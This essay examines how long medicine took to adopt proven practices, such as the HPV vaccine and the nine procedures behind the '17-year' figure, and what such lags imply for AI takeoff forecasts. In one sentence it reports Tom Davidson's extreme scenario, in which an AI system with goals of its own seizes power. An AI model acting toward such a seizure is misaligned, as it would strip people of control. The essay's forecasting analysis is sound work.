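# How long institutions take to adopt new practices, and what that implies for AI takeoff forecasts

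## What is an adoption lag, and why does it matter for AI takeoff?

An adoption lag is the time a new technology or practice takes to get from a stated starting point, such as the publication of a trial, to a stated level of use, such as half of the patients who could benefit. Historians, economists and health researchers have estimated these lags for drugs, vaccines, electric motors and computers, and their estimates range from weeks to decades. The lags matter for artificial intelligence because forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will change the world as it reaches and passes human ability, a transition they call takeoff. If hospitals, firms and governments adopt AI as slowly as hospitals adopted many proven treatments, the change could take decades even while the technology itself improves within months. Whether that inference holds depends on which development is lagging and what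 it is lagging behind.

### Four stages in the life of one vaccine

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did, distinguish four stages. Invention is the development of a new method. Innovation, or product development, turns the method into something people can use. Adoption is when one person, team or firm decides to use it, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. In their AI example, a large language model is an invention and an app that runs on it is a product. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) is a clearer example because each stage can be dated.

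HPV is a very common virus, and two of its types cause about 70% of cervical cancers. According to *A Pocket Manual for Human Papillomavirus Vaccines*, Ian Frazer and Jian Zhou made the key invention in Australia in 1991, when they built particles from a protein in the virus's outer shell. The particles contain no viral DNA, so they cannot infect anyone. Product development took another fifteen years, including seven years of clinical trials, and regulators licensed the first HPV vaccine, Gardasil, in 2006.

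Adoption then occurred each time a health ministry agreed to pay for the HPV vaccine, a clinic chose to offer it or a parent said yes. In mid-2006, the US government's vaccine advisory committee recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination Coverage Among Adolescent Girls, 2007–2012* (Stokley, Curtis and colleagues, 2013) tracked uptake using a yearly telephone survey that takes each teenager's vaccination history from medical records. The share of girls aged 13 to 17 with at least one dose rose from 25.1% in 2007 to 53.0% in 2011.

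Their data also show that adoption can lag far behind availability. By 2012, 84% of the unvaccinated girls had received another vaccine at a clinic. If clinics had given the HPV vaccine at those visits, coverage could have reached 92.6%. Parents who did not plan to vaccinate most often said that the vaccine was unnecessary or that nobody had recommended it.

### One history, several lags

By one measure, the HPV vaccine took two years to reach its users in England. The national programme began in September 2008, according to the UK government's *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination Coverage in England, 2008/09 to 2013/14*. In the 2009/10 school year, 76.4% of girls aged 12 and 13 completed all three doses, according to an earlier UK government report.

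The lag is ten years if it is measured instead from the first licence in 2006 until about half of American girls aged 13 to 17 had completed the recommended course. That share was 49.5% in the 2016 US survey. If the lag is measured from Frazer and Zhou's particles in 1991 and a single dose counts, it is twenty years, because the share of American girls with at least one dose passed half in 2011.

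Some of this variation is real. England gave most of its target group a full course while the United States was struggling to reach most of its own with one dose. The rest comes from how the lag is measured. In 2011, 53.0% of American girls had at least one dose but only 34.8% had all three, so whether the vaccine had passed the halfway mark depends on which figure is used. Measuring from the discovery that HPV causes cervical cancer, in the 1970s and 1980s, would add about a decade to the longest figure. The much-repeated claim that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice depends on similar choices, and a lag means little without a stated starting point, level of use and population.

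### The logistic curve

Plots of uptake over time often look like a stretched S. The usual formula for that shape is the logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

S(t) is the share of eligible people who use the innovation at time t. The constant t0 is the date of 50% uptake, because the exponential equals 1 when t = t0, which makes S one half. The constant k sets the steepness of the curve. The curve solves dS/dt = kS(1 − S). A natural interpretation is that new adoptions come fastest when there are many users to imitate and many non-users left to persuade, and slowly when either group is small.

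Because k is hard to picture, researchers tend to report the time uptake takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Uptake is 10% when exp(−k(t − t0)) = 9, which happens ln 9 / k years before t0. By symmetry, it reaches 90% the same number of years after t0. The rise therefore takes 2 ln 9 / k = ln 81 / k years, or about 4.39 / k. Conversely, k is ln 81 divided by the 10–90% time, so a ten-year rise means k is about 0.44 per year.

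Yearly data from the CDC, the US public health agency, show how well the formula fits a real case, the teenage booster vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough. Coverage rose from 10.8% in 2006 to 55.6% in 2009 and 84.6% in 2012. It then almost leveled off, reaching only 89.6% in 2021.

A logistic curve through the first and third points has a k of about 0.64, which gives a 10–90% time of 6.9 years. But it gives 45% for the middle point, 2009, when the survey found 55.6%. The error comes from the formula's assumption that everyone eventually adopts. If the ceiling is 90%, which is roughly where coverage settled, the curve gives 53% for 2009, and the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling falls to 5.6 years. The estimated speed of adoption therefore depends on the assumed ceiling, which nobody knows early in a technology's life. The formula also suits practices that spread by imitation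 better than those introduced by command. England's HPV programme had almost no slow start, because coverage was already about as high in its first year as in its second.

### Practices that vanish and curves that have not finished

Survivorship bias affects nearly every estimate of an adoption lag. Suppose ten promising medical practices appear in the same year. Four reach half of eligible patients after ten years, and the other six fade away. A historian who starts from the practices in today's textbooks finds only those four and reports an average lag of ten years. That average is correct for the practices that succeeded, but it is a poor forecast for a new practice, which in this example is more likely than not to fade away.

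Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, show how easily the choice of cases and endpoints can skew an estimate of adoption lag. Strandberg (2025), in *In the wake of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study trial*, writes that important discoveries in medicine often need 20 to 30 years to become clinical practice, and gives statins as an example. More than two decades passed between Akira Endo's discovery of the first statin and the 1994 trial that showed fewer deaths among heart patients. Looking only at important discoveries partly selects for successes. Timing only statins, for instance, leaves out clofibrate, an earlier cholesterol drug whose serious side effects alarmed doctors. The 1994 trial is also an odd endpoint, because a successful trial is not routine use, and Strandberg considers statins underused even now.

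The other problem is that many adoption curves are still rising when somebody measures them. For example, a researcher in 2013 could not yet say how long American girls needed to reach 50% coverage with three doses of HPV vaccine, because the latest figure, for 2012, was 33.4%. Dropping such vaccines from the dataset removes slow cases, and entering the six years elapsed so far treats an unfinished wait as a finished one. Either way, the average lag comes out too short. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The right entry is "more than six years", which survival analysis can handle.

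Forecasts made by extrapolating the curve can be far off. One-dose coverage rose from 53.0% in 2011 to 53.8% in 2012, a change well within the survey's margin of error. A reader who took that for the ceiling would have forecast about 54% for 2016. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, run through the 2007 and 2011 figures, gives 84%. The survey's actual figure for girls in 2016 was 65.1%. Anyone who fits curves to AI use while it is still climbing faces the same uncertainty, with fewer years of data.

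### Two meanings of takeoff

In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett wrote that people who argue for a "slow" or "fast" AI takeoff often mean something quite different from what he had assumed. For adoption lags, the most important distinction is between takeoff in ability and takeoff in economic effect, which Tom Davidson draws in his *Takeoff speeds report*. Takeoff in ability is the improvement of AI systems as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Takeoff in economic effect, which Davidson calls impact takeoff, is the period from when AI has a noticeable effect to when it transforms the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by raising economic growth about tenfold.

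He measures the two differently. For ability, his main yardstick is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. Actual delays don't count, so a hospital that could automate its paperwork in ten months but takes twelve years does not slow takeoff on this measure.

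Institutions' hesitation to adopt AI counts toward the length of takeoff when takeoff is measured economically. Davidson's economic measure is the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%; the recent rate is about 3%. He adds that his economic figures leave out various possible delays, and that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities exist.

The economic takeoff can be slower or faster than the capability takeoff. Regulation and safety worries could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. But delays might also shrink as AI gets better, which would make the economic takeoff faster. In Davidson's extreme case, rules block nearly all economic use until an AI system with goals of its own seizes power, and the effect on the world arrives all at once. Some gaps between what AI can do and its effect on the world are not adoption lags.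 In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines, buildings and technology stays fixed, even if everyone adopts AI eagerly.

There was little sign of an economic takeoff by mid-2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of explosive growth. In June 2026, its researchers rated seven as neutral, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, with nothing decisive overall. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, have been rising since long before current AI. All twelve measure economic effects and inputs, so they are not enough to determine how fast AI's abilities are growing.

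Does slow adoption of AI delay the takeoff in ability, the takeoff in economic effect, or neither? If it delays only the economic effect, how capable will AI systems become before most institutions decide whether to adopt them?

Davidson points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to warning signs and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

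### Why look at medicine

Medicine has unusually good records of how long it takes to adopt new practices. Trials have publication dates, drugs have licence dates, expert committees date their recommendations, and surveys and insurance claims count who received what. Few other fields could supply data like the HPV series, which has yearly figures and margins of error. These records are still imperfect, though. In 2012, the response rate for the survey's mobile-phone sample was only 23.6%.

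Medicine is also an unusual field to generalize from when studying technology. A company cannot sell a drug until a regulator has licensed it, whereas anyone can release a chatbot without a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that such regulation limits how fast AI can spread in high-stakes work, and cite the supervision of medical devices as an example. Doctors can be sued if they depart from customary care and the patient is harmed, so they have a reason to wait for their colleagues to move first. Insurers or governments usually pay, so the doctor and patient who choose a treatment seldom bear its full price. This arrangement can delay a good treatment or speed its adoption, as with England's HPV programme, which reached three-quarters of its target group within two years.

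Feedback on the vaccine is also slow. Stokley and colleagues noted that documenting its full effect on cancer might take decades, because the cancers appear years after infection. A programmer who tries an AI coding tool usually knows the same day whether the code runs, so the history of medical adoption probably overstates the delay for uses like that. It should be a better guide to AI in courts, power plants and hospitals, where mistakes are serious and someone is held accountable for them.

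## Does medical research really take 17 years to reach practice?

The best-known claim about adoption lag in medicine is that research takes 17 years, on average, to reach practice. It is an obvious figure to cite for anyone who expects hospitals to adopt AI slowly. The claim rests mostly on a calculation that Balas and Boren published in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* in 2000. Their average is a fair summary of the nine procedures they looked at, but it is a poor guide to how long any one of them took, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for practices unlike them.

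### Nine procedures

Balas and Boren chose nine procedures that had both trial evidence and national data on their use. For each one, they took the latest rate of use they could find and divided it by the number of years between the landmark trial, meaning the study they counted as the first convincing evidence, and the date of that rate. This gave an average yearly rise for each procedure, and the average of the nine rises was 3.2 percentage points. At that pace, a practice that starts from zero reaches half of eligible patients in 50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years.

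Their table has no dates for the rates of use, but the reference list has most of them. For the two vaccines, for example, the source is the CDC's *Pneumococcal and Influenza Vaccination Levels Among Adults Aged ≥65 Years* (1997), which covers a 1995 survey. Using these dates, and the year of publication where the reference has no survey date, reproduces the 3.2.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use (year) | Rise per year, in points | Years to 50% at that pace |
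|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1995) | 2.0 | 24.5 |
| Clot-dissolving (thrombolytic) drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45.0 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1995) | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| Yearly eye exam for diabetics | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 10.7 |
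| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Stool test for hidden blood (bowel cancer) | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| Foot care for diabetics | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 12.5 |

Balas and Boren date the foot-care trial to 1993, apparently by mistake, since the article they cite for it appeared in 1989. Using 1989 instead lowers the average rise to 3.0 points and lengthens the lag to about 16.5 years.

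Seven of the nine practices are vaccinations, screening tests or routine checks, and the other two are drugs for people who have had a heart attack. Preventive care is easy for a busy doctor to put off, and nobody is visibly worse off the next day. The sample is therefore a poor basis for generalizing to surgery or cancer drugs, let alone software.

### Averaging speeds or averaging times

If one practice gains five percentage points of adoption a year and another gains one, they reach 50% after 10 and 50 years, an average of 30 years. But their average speed is three points a year, which would take them to 50% in under 17 years. Averaging speeds gives a shorter time whenever practices spread at different rates, because a very slow practice adds decades to the average time but lowers the average speed only slightly.

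Balas and Boren got 15.6 years by averaging speeds. Averaging the nine times in the last column instead gives 19.7 years, and the median time is 17.6. People who quote the 17-year figure usually mean how long a typical practice takes, so the times are more relevant than the speeds. Thrombolytic drugs account for much of the difference between the two averages. Without them, the other eight times average 16.5 years.

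The variation between procedures matters more than the choice of average. The slowest procedure takes more than five times as long as the fastest, and both were treatments or tests with good trial evidence in the same country. A forecaster who wants a base rate for how long hospitals will take to adopt an AI system should probably use a range of eight years to several decades instead of 17 years. That range covers only the time until half of eligible patients receive the treatment or test. Balas and Boren asked whether 50% was an acceptable threshold for success, and effects on patients or the economy can begin well before that point.

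### A straight line from zero

The times in the table assume that nobody used the procedure when the trial appeared and that use then rose by the same amount every year. Neither assumption fits the evidence well. The 1968 flu trial compared live and killed vaccines, so flu vaccination did not begin with it. CDC data on Americans aged 65 and over show that in the median state, flu coverage rose from 51% in 1993 to 66% in 1997, and pneumococcal coverage rose from 28% to 46%. These gains of about 3.8 and 4.5 points a year are roughly double the 2.0 in the table.

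A logistic curve is the natural alternative, but it needs a starting level above zero. If 1% of eligible patients were already receiving each procedure in the year of its trial, thrombolytic drugs reach 50% after about 26 years instead of 45. The stool test takes 9 years instead of 18, and foot care takes 7 instead of 12.5. The estimate for flu vaccination hardly changes, because its rate in the survey was already close to 50% and little extrapolation is needed.

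The nine times average 15.8 years with this method, or 17.4 years with a starting level of 5%. Reasonable ways of calculating the average put it between 15 and 21 years, while the estimate for a single procedure can change by decades.

### From 15.6 to 17, and to 23

The 17-year figure is the sum of several steps, including those before a trial is published. Lawrence Green, a public health researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, lists them in *Closing the chasm between research and practice* (2014). He gives about six months for a journal to accept a manuscript, six more to publish it and three for databases to index it. Reviewers and textbook writers then need six to 13 years to take up the evidence, and clinicians need another 9.3 years to act on it. If the review step takes six years, the total is a little under 17.

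With 13 years for that step, the total is between 23 and 24 years, and a range of 17 to 23 years now appears in the literature as a correction to the original figure. The correction has some merit. The six-year and 13-year figures both come from work on heart attack treatments by Antman and colleagues in 1992, but Balas and Boren used only the lower one, which they described as a minimum. They also applied it to vaccines, mammograms and foot care.

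But the correction goes wrong in the last step, because nobody measured the 9.3 years. Balas and Boren calculated it by subtracting the 6.3 years that evidence took to reach reviews and textbooks from the 15.6 years between the trial and 50% use. If the evidence instead takes 13.3 years, the same subtraction leaves 2.3 years for clinicians to act, and the total is still about 17. The 23-year figure adds seven years to one step without subtracting them from the next.

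The 17-year figure is the 15.6 years plus about a year of journal delays, and it covers the time from submitting a manuscript to reaching half of eligible patients. The division of that time into stages is much less reliable than the total.

### Where the 14% comes from

The 17-year figure often appears with the claim that only 14% of research ever benefits patients. *Overcoming challenges to dissemination and implementation of research findings in under-resourced countries*, for example, credits both numbers to Balas and Boren. The 14% does not come from the nine procedures. Green (2008), in *Making research relevant*, explains it as a sum of losses that Balas gathered from separate studies.

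Green's 2014 article gives the percentage lost at each stage. Investigators never submit about 18% of completed studies, often because they assume that no journal wants a negative result. Journals never accept 46% of the manuscripts that are submitted. Databases then lose about 35% of the published papers, mainly through inconsistent indexing, and systematic reviews and guidelines leave out half of the rest. That leaves 0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.144, or about 14% of completed studies.

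Multiplying these numbers doesn't make sense because they describe different bodies of research. The seven references behind Balas and Boren's estimate include a comparison of ways to find liver-disease trials, an article on publication delays in an Indian medical journal, and one on bias in research about cocaine and pregnancy. Several date from the 1980s. Green himself expected the indexing loss to shrink as databases improved.

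The 14% is also a share of studies, not treatments. Dozens of trials may test the same drug, and patients lose nothing when a guideline leaves out a badly designed one. An unpublished negative trial is a real loss, since it might have stopped doctors from using a useless treatment, but its absence doesn't keep an effective treatment from patients. The figure could therefore be about 14% even if clinicians adopted every effective treatment.

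The nine procedures don't support Green's further claim that nothing is lost after the guideline stage because practitioners eventually apply all the recommended practices. Balas and Boren's last step ends when half of patients receive a treatment, and thrombolytic drugs had reached 20% use 18 years after their trial.

The sentence that joins the two numbers also has a messy history. Green credits it to *Improving Preventive Care by Prompting Physicians* (Balas, Weingarten and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 33 trials of reminders to doctors. Its main finding, which deserves more attention than the slogan, is that reminders raised the rate of preventive care by 13.1 percentage points. That equals four years of the average rise in the nine procedures. For flu vaccination the gain was 18.3 points, or about nine years of the usual rise. Part of the lag evidently did not come from doctors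 needing to be persuaded.

### Other ways to get 17

Two other estimates of 17 years measure different things from the original, so they don't confirm it. Jonathan Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of citations, from recent papers to the papers they cited, and so on. The chain spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which keeps premature babies' lungs open, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for each of the other three. These figures give the age of the underlying research and don't show how many babies received the treatment. Wratschko's 2009 book on the drug industry gives a range of 10 to 17 years from discovering a drug to selling it.

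The agreement is probably a coincidence. Limited records may also contribute to it, because citation indexes go back only so far and tend to miss very long lags.

By 2011, 23 papers had quantified a time lag in health research, but few were comparable. They tended to measure the time to publication, a guideline or a regulator's approval, and only Balas and Boren's measured the time until clinicians used the practice. Lags varied widely even between the same two endpoints. Among papers cited in British guidelines, the time from publication to guideline ranged from 0 to 49 years, with a median of 8.

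The Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), a report on the failings of American health care, cites Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years between the discovery of a better treatment and its routine use. But Balas and Boren counted from the landmark trial, which can come long after the discovery, as it did with statins.

These choices affect estimates of the return on research spending. For British cardiovascular research between 1975 and 2005, the Health Economics Research Group at Brunel University and its partners estimated a return of about 9% a year from better health, assuming a 17-year lag. With a lag of 10 years the return is 13%, and with 25 years it is 6%. A later British study of cancer, *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, used 15 years. It took the average age of the papers cited in cancer guidelines, which was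 8 years, and added about 7 for the time before publication and after the guideline. It also used low and high alternatives of 10 and 20 years, which it acknowledged were arbitrary.

### Five cancer practices

*Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021) improved on the original method, which extrapolated a straight line from one survey. It followed published data on the use of five cancer prevention and screening practices in the United States until use passed 50%.

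| Practice | Landmark study | First guideline | Uptake passes 50% | Years from study to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1971 | 1980 | 1992 | 21 |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1996 | 1992 | 13 |
| Colorectal cancer screening | 1993 | 1996 | 2008 | 15 |
| HPV test alongside a Pap smear | 1999 | 2004 | 2013 | 14 |
| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2006 | 2016 | 14 |

The average is 15.4 years, almost the same as Balas and Boren's 15.6 years for the same interval, from publication to 50% use. Khan and colleagues report their average as 15 and call it a marginal improvement on 17, but the 17 covers a different interval. Their five practices are also too different from Balas and Boren's nine to support a trend in either direction.

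Mammography is in both samples, with a lag of 10.7 years in Balas and Boren's and 21 years in Khan and colleagues'. The two teams broadly agree on when use reached 50%, since Balas and Boren's line gets there in late 1992 and the survey data passed 50% that year. The lags differ because Khan and colleagues start from the first results of a New York trial in 1971, whereas Balas and Boren start from a follow-up of the same trial in 1982.

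Bowel cancer screening has a similar problem. Khan and colleagues count from 1993, the year of the first trial they considered conclusive, but the stool test was already in use by then. Balas and Boren list its use at 17% in 1992. The 2008 figure also includes people who had a colonoscopy or sigmoidoscopy (examinations of the bowel with a camera), so it doesn't measure how far the test from the 1993 trial had spread.

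For advice to quit smoking, 13 years is an upper limit. The first available survey, in 1992, found that doctors had already advised 51.2% of smokers to quit, so uptake may have passed 50% some years earlier. This was also the practice that spread without a guideline, since the first one came out four years later. Using the guideline's date as a proxy for adoption would give 17 years, which is too long.

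The HPV test's lag is the least certain of the five. There was no national series, so Khan and colleagues relied on studies from Minnesota and Maryland, where uptake passed 50% in 2013. A national survey two years later found that 81% of women had had a recent Pap smear, but only a third reported an HPV test with it. In New Mexico, the share rose from 5.2% in 2007 to 19.1% in 2012. If that pace continued, it would reach half in about 2023, which would make the lag 24 years and raise the average for all five practices to 17.4. This straight-line projection is no more reliable than Balas and Boren's, but it shows how much one choice of data can change an average of five practices.

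The 14-year lag for the HPV vaccine includes four years before the vaccine was licensed, and counting girls who had received a single dose would shorten the lag to nine years.

National averages also hide differences between groups. Colorectal screening rates passed 50% among non-Hispanic white Americans in 2005, Black Americans in 2008 and Hispanic Americans in 2018. The lag for Hispanic Americans was 25 years, compared with the 15 years in the table.

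Khan and colleagues had to leave out some practices, which probably biased their average in both directions. They dropped lung cancer screening, which had a recent guideline and uptake below 5%. Leaving out a practice that was still being adopted probably makes the average too short. They also could not include cancer treatments, because new evidence changed the guidelines before anyone could track uptake of the old ones. Those treatments may be the fastest-moving parts of medicine, so leaving them out probably makes the average too long. Surveys of AI use face the same difficulty when a new model replaces the one that respondents were asked about.

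### A number that survives its critics

Researchers still routinely quote the 17-year figure. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, counted 2,237 citations of Balas and Boren in PubMed by April 2025. They then read the 135 English-language papers from 2024 and early 2025 that cited it. Of these, 77 referred specifically to the 17-year gap, and another 28 cited Balas and Boren for the general point that implementation takes too long. The three researchers work in implementation science, the study of how to get proven practices into use, and say that others in the field use the number to justify the field's existence.

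Critics of the 17-year figure make four objections. The original article is more nuanced than the slogan. Its evidence is 25 years old and predates smartphones, social media and most of the methods implementation researchers now use. Nobody has established how quickly research should reach practice. A single number makes a messy, political process look linear.

The objection that the evidence is old is weaker than it sounds. Khan and colleagues' two newest practices, the HPV test and the HPV vaccine, spread well into the smartphone era and still took about 14 years each on their count. Thomson and colleagues offer no newer measurement. Their better argument is about the right speed: low-risk practices with strong evidence can move quickly, but others can move too fast. Their example is ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people took for COVID-19 without good evidence. Some of any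 lag is time spent finding out whether a practice works, so a forecaster can't treat all of it as friction that a better-run institution would remove.

A study now under way will answer a narrower question. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues published its protocol, *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, in April 2026, before they had results. They will examine 159 articles reporting randomised trials of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, used to treat anaemia in people with chronic kidney disease. For each article, they will record when the results first became public, whether in a preprint, a trial registry or a journal, and trace citations forward to the first systematically derived clinical recommendation that used them.

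The study's endpoint is a guideline recommendation, so it cannot measure whether clinicians use the practice. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may ignore a guideline, or may act on a trial before any guideline exists, as doctors did with advice on smoking. They also note that their sample is unusual, because all 159 articles come from the reviews behind a single kidney guideline. The sample includes only trials that reached a recommendation.

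That selection will bias one of the comparisons they plan, between trials published before 2000, in 2000–2011, in 2012–2019 and after 2019. A trial from 1990 could be in the sample even if guidelines took 30 years to use it, but one from 2021 can be there only if guideline writers picked it up within a few years. Adoption will therefore look faster for recent trials even if nothing has changed. The remedy is to include trials that no guideline has used yet and treat them as censored. Alper and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for later studies with their method.

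## Which steps between discovery and routine use take the longest?

For new drugs, the longest step after discovery is usually testing in patients, which takes most of a decade. For psychological therapies and public health measures, agreeing on a policy and finding people to carry it out take up more of the time. An average such as 17 years doesn't show this difference, but several studies have timed the steps separately. Their figures give a rough idea of which delays would shrink if the evidence could be analysed much faster.

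### Six histories, step by step

*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) traces seven treatments and health policies from discovery to use in the United Kingdom. It measures the time from when researchers have defined a treatment and chosen it for testing to the start of a national rollout. Each step ends when the next one starts, even if work on the earlier step continues. For example, a community study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms (bulges in the body's main artery that can burst) began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but it counts as only five years because the first large randomised trial started in 1989.

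The table gives the years in each step for six of the histories.

| | Discovery to first study in people | Early trials | Main trials to first research review | Review to first policy | Policy to rollout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Aneurysm screening | 0 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Passive smoking: evidence to widespread bans | 14 | – | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
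| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | – | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Early intervention for schizophrenia | 6 | – | – | 7 | 5 | 18 |

Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, took 23 years to go from discovery to routine use, and the longest step was the ten years between the start of its main trials and the first review of the research. For olanzapine, an antipsychotic, the early trials took longest, at seven of 20 years. For aneurysm screening, the longest step was between its main trial and the first review, at 14 of 26 years. Waiting for that trial was justified because screening finds some aneurysms that would never have burst, and repairing them is risky, so it took a large trial to find out whether screening did more good than harm.

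For passive smoking, the longest step was the 19 years between the first review of the evidence and the first policy statement. Britain took even longer to ban tobacco advertising widely, doing so 54 years after the first evidence that smoking causes ill health. Thirty of those years fell between review and policy.

No single step dominates the history of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy, as a treatment for depression. The longest was the 15 years before the first study in people. The last step took ten years, which Hanney and colleagues attribute to a shortage of trained therapists in the National Health Service (NHS). The government eventually paid to train more. For early intervention, in which specialist services treat people soon after psychosis begins, the longest step was the seven years from the first study in people to a policy. That policy came before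 anyone had reviewed the research.

The zeros for the two drugs don't mean that doctors changed their habits immediately. *Seven Case Studies of time lags*, which Hanney and colleagues published alongside the main article, dates the first human dose of amlodipine to January 1983, so the drug's measured lag ran from about 1980 to about 2003. But Pfizer launched it in Britain in 1990, only about ten years after its discovery, and doctors had been prescribing it for more than a decade by 2003. Part of the seven-year wait for a policy arose because NICE, which writes guidelines for the NHS, did not exist until 1999.

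Across the six histories, the step from policy to rollout accounts for 17 of 175 years, or about a tenth. This understates how long it takes to change people's behaviour, because the measurement ends when the rollout begins, whereas Balas and Boren measure until half of eligible patients receive a treatment. Some of the dates are also estimates, and all the histories end in success. Hanney and colleagues warn against generalising from so few cases.

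### Eight to ten years in trials

Drug companies record their trial dates, so the figures for drugs come from larger samples. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) uses survey data from ten companies on 106 randomly chosen drugs first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. Phase I trials mainly test safety, phase II trials look for a workable dose and early signs of benefit, and phase III trials test in large groups whether the drug works. On average, phase II began 19.8 months after phase I, phase III began 30.3 months after that, and the company applied for approval 30.7 months later. Approval took another 16.0 months. Testing therefore took about five-sixths of the total of 96.8 months, or about eight years.

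The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was approving drugs faster by then, but they were not reaching the market any sooner. Compared with an earlier sample of drugs that entered trials between 1983 and 1994, approval took 2.2 months less and testing took 8.7 months more.

More recent estimates of clinical development time are no shorter. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, with little change over the decade. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years for 2011–2020, including 1.3 years of regulatory review. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug firms, reports 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9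 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. These sources define their samples differently, so the higher figures don't prove that development has slowed, but they show no sign of a lasting speed-up.

Part of this time goes to recruiting patients, which took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Companies use those gaps to decide whether to continue, to find money and staff, and to prepare the next study.

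The period before clinical trials takes longer than testing, unless the count starts late in a drug's development. *Timelines of translational science* counts from the beginnings of the technology behind a drug and finds a median of 29 years to the start of clinical trials and 36 years to the first approval.

### From published trial to recommendation

The best-known evidence on slow guidelines concerns streptokinase, a thrombolytic drug for heart attacks. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) pooled the drug's trials in date order and recalculated the result after each one. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the odds of dying were 26% lower with the drug (95% confidence interval 8% to 41%). Researchers then ran another 25 trials with 34,542 patients, which narrowed the interval but barely changed the estimate.

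A companion study by Antman's group compared such results with the advice in textbooks and review articles. Rennie and Chalmers recount in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* that 13 years passed between when the evidence could have shown that thrombolytic drugs worked and when more than half of the experts recommended them. For antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots from forming, the delay was ten years. The argument over whether research takes 17 or 23 years to reach practice centres on the 13-year figure.

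Calling all 13 years from 1973 to 1986 a waste is partly hindsight. In 1973 hardly anyone pooled trials in this way, and the word "meta-analysis" dates from 1976. Testing for significance after every new trial also produces more false positives than testing once. Doctors who wanted one convincing trial had to wait until 1986, when an Italian study of 11,712 patients reported its results.

The experts who still held back after that are harder to excuse. The 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* described the treatment's benefits as unproven, five years after a systematic review had established them.

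New cancer treatments now reach guidelines faster. In *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) examined every update to the German national cancer guidelines from 2022 to 2024 and found 22 newly recommended treatments. The average time from the first human trial to the recommendation was 9.05 years. Recommendations based on phase III trials came an average of 1.7 years after the trial's publication, while those based on phase I or II trials took three years, perhaps because committees have less reason to act quickly on weaker evidence.

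Delays vary widely around the averages. One guideline took up a trial almost 12 years after publication, and a few recommended a treatment before its trial results were out. The sample also leaves out useful results that no committee has taken up yet.

### Three kinds of waiting

Much of this time is spent waiting for biological outcomes. A trial of a heart drug, for example, has to last until enough patients have had heart attacks or died. Some of the time goes to applications, regulators' reviews, literature searches and guideline meetings. The rest is spent getting people to change, which includes training staff, altering habits and winning political arguments.

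The ASCOT trial, which compared amlodipine with an older blood pressure drug, is an unusually clear example of how these steps add up. It recruited patients from February 1998 to May 2000, with five years of follow-up planned. In October 2004 the trial's safety monitors recommended stopping early because patients on the older drug were dying at a higher rate. The results appeared in September 2005. NICE had already arranged to revise its guideline early in anticipation, and in 2006 it moved amlodipine's drug class from third choice to first choice for many patients. The trial took more than seven years from first patient to publication, and the guideline change took about one more.

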